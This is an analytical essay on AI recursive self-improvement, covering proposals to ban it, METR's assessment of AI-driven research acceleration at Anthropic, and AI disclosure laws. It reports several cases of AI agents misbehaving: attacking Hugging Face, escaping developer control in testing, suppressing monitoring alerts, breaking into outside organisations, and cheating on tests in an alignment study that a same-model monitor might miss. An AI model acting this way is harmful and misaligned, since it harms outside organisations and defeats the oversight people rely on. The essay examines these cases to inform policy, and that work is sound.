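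The offer commits Anthropic to little until someone builds the verification tools, and the word "expect" leaves it room to refuse even then. Aguirre wants the company to stop first and then press for a law. Anthropic replies that a pause by one developer would mostly change which developer leads. MIRI's estimate partly supports this: a pause by the whole United States might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The campaigners and the company agree most clearly on public investment in hardware verification, which Brakel requests.

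### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks much of this debate confuses two processes. In Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Weak recursion is familiar from smiths using iron tools to make more iron and railways carrying the materials for new railways. Ball says that strong recursion has never happened, as far as anyone knows.

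Ball thinks METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is good evidence of weak recursion. The finding concerned improvement on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, guided by goals that human managers set. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures.

Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress than anyone has yet seen and make models more dangerous in fields such as chemistry and cryptography. He therefore supports embedded evaluators, disclosure of incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits of whether companies follow their own safety practices. But he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, because the same abilities could produce new medicines and materials, and companies rely on AI to monitor agents and do safety research.

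He also thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws worldwide to prevent it. Ball and Aguirre are therefore closer on full RSI than their rhetoric suggests, but they disagree about how much of the work leading to it the law should prohibit.

Ball's categories are clear at the extremes, but a company could move from one to another through changes that each seem modest. It might let AI choose the experiments, then the research programme, then the standard for success. A law that banned only strong recursion would have to specify the step at which human control became nominal, and the weeks-long A-Evolve-Training run shows how hard that would be.

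### AI as normal technology

The Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether rapid AI research would quickly transform the world. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. For example, factories had electric motors long before their owners rearranged buildings and jobs to take full advantage of them.

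On this view, a developer that doubled the pace of its research would not make hospitals or governments change twice as fast. Anthropic accepts part of the argument. It notes that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however much intelligence is applied, and it expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of most people's lives even after full recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They want society to become more resilient, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. They think trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone more dependent on those organisations. MIRI's team answers that some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against.

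Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs and economic upheaval, but it offers less protection from a system that acts without anyone adopting it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody at the company had bought or installed them.

### Incumbents and China

Some opponents fear that restrictions would protect the companies already in front. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, makes this case in a post quoted by Willison (2026). If a leading company really wanted to slow RSI, Howard argues, it would stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing while the others caught up. He accuses Anthropic of using its top model for frontier research while hindering outsiders who try to do the same. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would spread the technology as widely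 as possible.

Rules can favour large companies because compliance costs money. Compliance costing $20 million a year would take 0.04 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $50 billion, but 40 per cent from a start-up earning $50 million. Governments can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable developers. A halt on training would be harder to make fair. Under MIRI's treaty, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models, while a newcomer couldn't legally train a competing model above the limit.

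Some supporters of a ban also fear dominance. The statement that Aguirre and Tegmark signed in November 2026 accuses Anthropic of a "reckless bid for technological dominance" and calls for curbs on its political influence. But Howard's remedy would give more people the means to automate AI research, which is what Aguirre most wants to prevent.

Competition with China is a separate argument against stopping. The strongest version is that an American ban would leave an authoritarian state with the most capable AI. The United States would then have less influence over how anyone used the technology and less ability to defend itself against it. If MIRI's six-month estimate is right, the American lead could disappear quickly.

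This objection is powerful against a ban in one country. It is weaker against a verified agreement that also binds China, although nobody has shown that such an agreement is possible. The objection also assumes that the winner could control what it built. If strong recursion would produce systems that no government could control, reaching it first would be no advantage.

### What a ban could cost safety research

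Ball's claim that AI can make AI safer has some experimental support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was in its fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

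For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and used the model's score to plan the next attempt. The score was the geometric mean of results from three to five safety tests, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement. The researchers threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities on three standard tests. They also hid one safety test from the agents to check that the improvement was real.

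The agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the result on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven faults that people had tackled. But the researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent.

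In the result most relevant to RSI, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours correcting a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. A rule barring AI from helping to train frontier models would, on its face, have prohibited this work.

However, the researchers chose the ten faults partly because good tests for them already existed. The dangers that most worry supporters of a ban, such as a model that hides its aims, are much harder to score. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A monitor caught agents cheating, for example by secretly using test data, in 2.4 per cent of about 1,600 transcripts. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it could have missed cheating that the model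 doesn't recognise.

A well-designed ban might allow most such research. Half an hour on one chip is about 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval. The treaty's limits on research would be a bigger obstacle, because a better training method can make a model more useful as well as safer. A freeze would also leave safety researchers with today's AI assistants for as long as it lasted. MIRI's team accepts this drawback, arguing that early systems may not be able to solve the hard alignment problems and that building more capable ones to try would bring the danger closer.

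### The facts that divide them

The debate depends largely on whether AI can learn to choose good research directions. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, describes the disagreement in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Doubters see today's systems as pattern-matchers that lack the imagination for conceptual leaps. Others think these systems can combine enough human ideas, and test them quickly enough, to design something better than themselves.

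Anthropic gave models the record of real research sessions up to a decision and asked them for the next step. At moments Anthropic picked because the researcher had gone off course, a Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Where the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. These early results fit Ball's picture of a powerful assistant better than Aguirre's picture of an autonomous builder, but they describe models from early 2026.

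Both sides also need to know how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research. Scher notes that earlier studies disagree and that no public evidence has settled the question. If progress needs huge experiments, inspectors can find the data centres and a treaty is enforceable, but the shortage of chips would also slow any runaway improvement. If a few hundred chips are enough, supporters of a ban face a harder problem, because runaway improvement is more likely and a ban is much harder to enforce.

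Safety researchers do not yet know how far the August result extends beyond faults that already have good tests. If present models can help solve the harder problems, a halt on training new ones would hinder safety research less, and researchers could use the time well. But if only more capable models can help, a halt could last for decades without producing the alignment methods needed to end it.

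## How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and whether outsiders can tell

Most arguments for and against a ban depend on how much AI already speeds up AI development. Anthropic is the best-documented case because METR reviewed both of the company's 2026 risk reports and spent 11 weeks examining its internal data.

### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion in May but thought the report didn't adequately support it.

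Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked another path to the same danger, since AI could speed up AI research substantially well before it could automate all of it.

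METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence about a released model, since many outsiders have had the chance to try, but it is no help in assessing a model that only its developer uses.

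METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. It wrote the updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so in this case outside criticism seems to have improved the report, though the risk rating did not change.

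### The public and private August reports

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, rated the risk from automated research "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, the company was less confident in this rating than before because models scored so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a good research model from a better one.

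In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", which is its threshold. The private version was much less definite, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

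Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left readers with the wrong impression. If an estimate of 1.97 could be off by 10 per cent, the real figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, and nobody can say whether it is above or below 2. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

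METR describes the threshold as an early warning. Models can cross it while they are still fairly safe, and the company is supposed to use the remaining time to prepare. METR could therefore think that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed it and still agree that they posed little risk.

Much of that time had passed when METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the report's cut-off date. During those weeks, Anthropic finished training at least two newer models. If research was moving at twice its old speed, the 16 weeks produced roughly as much progress as 32 weeks once had. Zvi Mowshowitz noted when the August report came out that the company's independent trust hadn't requested an outside review. METR reviewed the report as part of a larger project that Anthropic had invited it to join.

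### Eleven weeks of access

METR published the results of that project on the same day, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked from mid-August to late October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes at length METR's account of its access to Anthropic's internal information. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, and figures for training compute and spending on running AI agents. It also saw headcounts, counts of code, staff surveys by team, and documents on autonomous research by AI. It interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics by agreement,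 and Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases.

METR believes the two employees it worked with most were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They met with METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. This must have helped METR understand the data, but it also means that the people METR was checking told it what much of the evidence meant.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

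Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom contributed fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that its latest view was right.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR as a whole believed the rate had doubled, though with some internal disagreement and uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If he is right, METR is less likely to have been looking for this result.

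### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Even someone who read the full report might have reached a different conclusion. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

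Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

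McCandlish's second argument is a reasonable one against publishing the full report, because if a particular training technique explains the acceleration, other developers could copy it. But it doesn't justify withholding the report from a government agency or a second reviewer bound to secrecy. A second team with the same access could tell the public whether it had reached the same conclusion without revealing any techniques. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

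The redaction terms were much looser than those for the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic, which let the company make only narrowly defined redactions. McCandlish said the assessment began well before that arrangement and was separate from it. The next METR report on Anthropic should therefore show whether the newer terms make a difference.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. It is less clear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. Reaching the threshold brings new duties and bad publicity, but the company was about to go public, and investors might welcome the news that its products were improving twice as fast as before.

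### From the prospectus to the threshold

The week METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR, but she was giving her own opinion, took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

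Later in November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on a forecast, as its policy allows. Such a declaration can be correct even if every existing model falls short, so the company could, without contradicting itself, find that a particular new model was below the threshold.

Within three months, Anthropic went from "not yet by a factor of 2" to declaring the threshold met. The public learned from METR's review that the private estimate in August was already very close to the threshold, which outsiders could not have discovered from the public report alone.

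It is much less clear that METR caused the declaration. Anthropic had started the project earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and McCandlish had already promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Newer models had arrived, and the company had a strong legal reason to be frank in November, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Any of these could have led to the same announcement without an outside reviewer.

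### Whether the benchmark index really doubled its pace

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had apparently made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

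Outsiders could not have drawn the same line, because it runs through models the public has never used. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's published estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models raised it to 1.9.

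A jump happens once, perhaps because a company trains a larger model than before, while a faster trend keeps adding to progress every year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data quite well. The user accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone.

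The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which puts the old trend at about 15. If the jump was real and the later trend is 1.63 times the old one, Anthropic should expect to gain about 25 points in the next year. Both rates would be a marked acceleration, but only 29 points a year is close to double the old trend. Results from a few more models should help show which rate is more accurate.

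METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's training runs kept growing but no faster than before. More computing power for running models is harder to rule out as a cause from the published evidence. A model often does better on a difficult problem if it can work for longer or make several attempts, so a company could raise its benchmark scores partly by spending more on each task. METR saw the agents' spending, but the public can't tell how much of the rise in scores it explains. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 note for METR surveys ways to compare agents whose performance changes with spending.

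The restriction to "well-specified tasks" also matters. Benchmarks need answers that can be scored, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with such answers, so models may improve fastest on the work that benchmarks measure. Choosing which experiment is worth running is much harder to score. A doubling on the index could therefore coincide with much slower improvement in research judgement, which Dean Ball and others think AI still lacks.

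### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. She says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

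Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before, and also twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. Suppose the company used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gains 20. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra 10 points, Anthropic would gain 12 points without it, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. On this simple reading, METR's central estimates would meet the first condition and narrowly miss the second.

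That reading could easily be wrong. If the remaining problems have become harder, people working without AI might now gain fewer than 10 points a year, in which case AI would be more than doubling their pace. Based on the published evidence, Cotra thinks the threshold has been crossed. The disagreement shows that the policy is hard to apply, even for a reviewer with 11 weeks of access, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without its own models.

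Staff surveys seem to measure the speedup more directly, but they rely on people's guesses about how long work would have taken without AI, often for tasks they would never have attempted alone. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The Indian Express reported that by October, users of the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, and keen users may be more likely to respond.

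Measuring how much code Anthropic produces does not rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that coding agents alone must nevertheless have more than doubled researchers' output, because every standard economic model he tried gives that result. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Kwa was giving his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree.

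### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling productivity

Cotra shows how a twelvefold gain in productivity could be consistent with progress that has only doubled. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from software. When compute and software each contribute half of normal progress, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

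Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter about equally, and the pace of software progress grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling the pace takes nine times the work. The table applies these assumptions to several levels of productivity and assumes that computing power for both purposes stays on its old trend.

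| Researchers' productivity with AI | Pace of software progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The surveys are therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up research substantially, even if staff exaggerate a great deal. If their productivity had risen sixfold instead of twelvefold, overall progress would still be 1.7 times as fast as before. But the same error would move Anthropic from above its threshold to below it, so the surveys can't establish whether the pace has doubled.

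The table also leaves out that research gets harder as it advances, so faster progress makes it harder sooner. Cotra therefore thinks the gain in productivity has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace, and that it might need to be around tenfold after several months of acceleration. Some of the rise from 4 to 12 times in the polls between March and October may only have kept progress from slowing down.

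### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A year of faster progress doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. In a July 2026 note on a new economic model, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

Suppose a developer gains 10 points of capability, and the better model then helps it gain more. If each further round produces 90 per cent of the previous gain, the first adds 9 points and the fifth adds 5.9. If each produces 110 per cent, the first adds 11 points and the fifth adds 16.1. After one round the two cases differ by only 2 points, which is far too little to detect with estimates as imprecise as METR's. By the fifth round the gains differ by about 10 points, which is easier to detect, but there is much less time left to react.

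Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable model. He thinks METR's findings matter a lot for the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.

The second stage depends on whether researchers run short of computing power for experiments. In a pessimistic model, labour substitutes so poorly for experiments that even unlimited labour could only double the pace of software progress. If software normally accounts for half of AI progress, the overall pace could never exceed 1.5 times what it was before. METR's central estimate of 2 times contradicts that model, although its low estimate of 1.3 doesn't. Davidson concludes that the strongest version of the bottleneck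 argument, which he has seen economists endorse, is wrong. He always found it more plausible that the shortage would appear later, which a twofold acceleration doesn't rule out.

Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs. Progress would then slow if developers could not keep enlarging those runs, however many AI researchers they had. Davidson thinks METR's failure to find an approaching bottleneck counts somewhat against this, but METR had only limited confidence on that point, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

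At the third stage, some of the recent acceleration came from research becoming temporarily easier, for example because reinforcement learning opened up new ways to improve models. Davidson points out that a sceptic who attributes most of the acceleration to this has to accept that research effort is more productive than it seemed. Higher productivity also strengthens the feedback, but only while the easy gains last.

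Overall, he concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion afterwards has become moderately more likely but is not inevitable. This seems to be about as much as the evidence supports. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

Anthropic's agent workforce may have grown because its models got better or because the company ran more copies of them. If most of the recent growth came from extra copies, it depended on buying or renting more chips, and it will slow when chips run short. METR had figures for spending on agents over time, so it may know how much each cause contributed, but readers of the public report don't.

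### Claims that outsiders have checked less

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so a model that overestimates AI's contribution would inflate the figure. The figure also measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster it gets done. A company could gain little from letting Claude lead a quarter of its projects if they were the least important ones.

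Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures to predict that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published figures reaches about 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. Growth must stop at 100 per cent and may slow before then, because the last tasks that people still do may be the hardest to hand over. Two data points are too few to show when it will slow.

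Revenue is easier for outsiders to follow, but it can make acceleration look greater than it is. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that combined revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Much of this rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company is growing faster than before.

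OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated research intern on its own measurements. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards its planned automated AI researcher. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't confirm either statement, though a doubling at one leading developer makes rapid progress at another more believable.

An outside reviewer could test the intern claim more easily than Anthropic's threshold, because nobody would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. The reviewer could take a random sample of the research tasks OpenAI had given the system and count how many it finished without a person stepping in. The sample would have to include failures, and the reviewer would need to know who had chosen the tasks, since a company could make its system look good by assigning it only tasks it does well.

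Google would be harder to assess against its own policy, because the policy refers to substantial acceleration without giving a figure. A reviewer who spent 11 weeks there and found a 1.9-fold acceleration would still have to decide whether that was substantial.

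## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Anthropic invited METR to examine it, so the case provides little evidence about developers that would rather keep their research private. For the rest of the industry, there is good evidence about what companies publish, some about how they respond to disclosure laws, and very little about whether disclosure has changed their decisions. Nobody has measured how disclosure affects harm from AI. Researchers have measured its effect on harm from hospitals, factories and restaurants, with mixed results.

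### What companies publish voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100, with one point for each piece of information they adequately disclose about their main model and how they run it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

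| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies prepared for the Index | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports, plus the team's own research on six companies | 41 |

The drop in 2025 probably overstates how much less open the industry became, because the team rewrote the indicators and added some secretive companies, such as xAI. The rise in 2024 is easier to interpret. When the team asked for reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so a request from academics, with a public ranking to follow, was enough to make them more open.

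The improvement didn't last. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI's by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5. The new indicators may explain part of this, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used to train its model but did not do so in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This matters for safety because a model trained on a test's answers can score well without having the ability the test measures.

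IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes from these differences that openness depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a high one.

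The Index wasn't designed to track self-improving AI. It does cover how a company divides computing power among its teams, which could help outsiders estimate how much goes to research. But a company could get full marks without disclosing how much of that research is done by AI or what agents may do without approval, because no indicator covers either.

### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month after the latest Index came out. OpenAI had already published a safety framework voluntarily for more than two years, as Hyperdimensional pointed out, so the law's requirement to publish one changed little there. But OpenAI is now legally required to follow its framework. Large developers can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document or report an incident, or if they make a materially false statement about compliance,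 according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year.

Outsiders can see whether a company has published its framework, but not much else. The summaries of internal risk that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. When the article appeared in early 2026, the office had not yet released its official reporting system. Incident reports won't be public either. The office will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries of them once a year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation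 May Serve as a Model* (2025), and the first is due in 2027.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public accusations so far fit that prediction, including The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

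In another case, the newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* alleges that users of Google's Deep Think system apparently had access to a new model for a week before Google announced it. During that time, Google cited safety tests of the previous model. Google said it had also run additional tests that confirmed the model was safe to launch. SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so whether Google complied depends largely on whether this model qualified as new or substantially modified. Someone with access to Google's records could easily find out, but the law doesn't assign anyone to check.

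There is even less evidence from Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine developers under them until a year later. Under the code of practice, developers send their main safety reports to the Commission and don't have to publish them in full. Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on the 2025 Index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about areas like usage policies. That isn't strong evidence that the code made them more open, because companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

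### What the reporting rules missed

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims.

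SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these cases. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and agents can break into another company's servers without hurting anyone. Developers must also report harm from an actual catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The deception category might cover a problem OpenAI disclosed in October, when it said agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Anthropic's models also broke into three outside organisations, and the company may not have had to report those cases either.

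The complaint also says that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to report incidents doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed them. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to bypass other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

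The lawsuit makes two claims, under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control. If that argument succeeds, developers could face penalties for false safety claims that no disclosure law required them to make, which might also lead them to say less. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could cost it far more.

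In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Disclosure may not have caused the stronger safeguards, because a company whose agents have just attacked another business has good reason to improve its testing environment even if the public never finds out.

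Publicity had a clearer effect on California's government. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on stronger rules, including a definition of reportable incidents that would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the resulting recommendations, which are still proposals, include independent testing throughout a model's development and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

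*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-authors, describes producing evidence for later rules as one of SB 53's main purposes. One of the 13 has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. In this case, though, the evidence that visibly influenced officials came from a public attack and the companies' own accounts of such incidents. The public cannot know whether confidential filings under SB 53 also influenced them.

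### Hospitals, factories and restaurants

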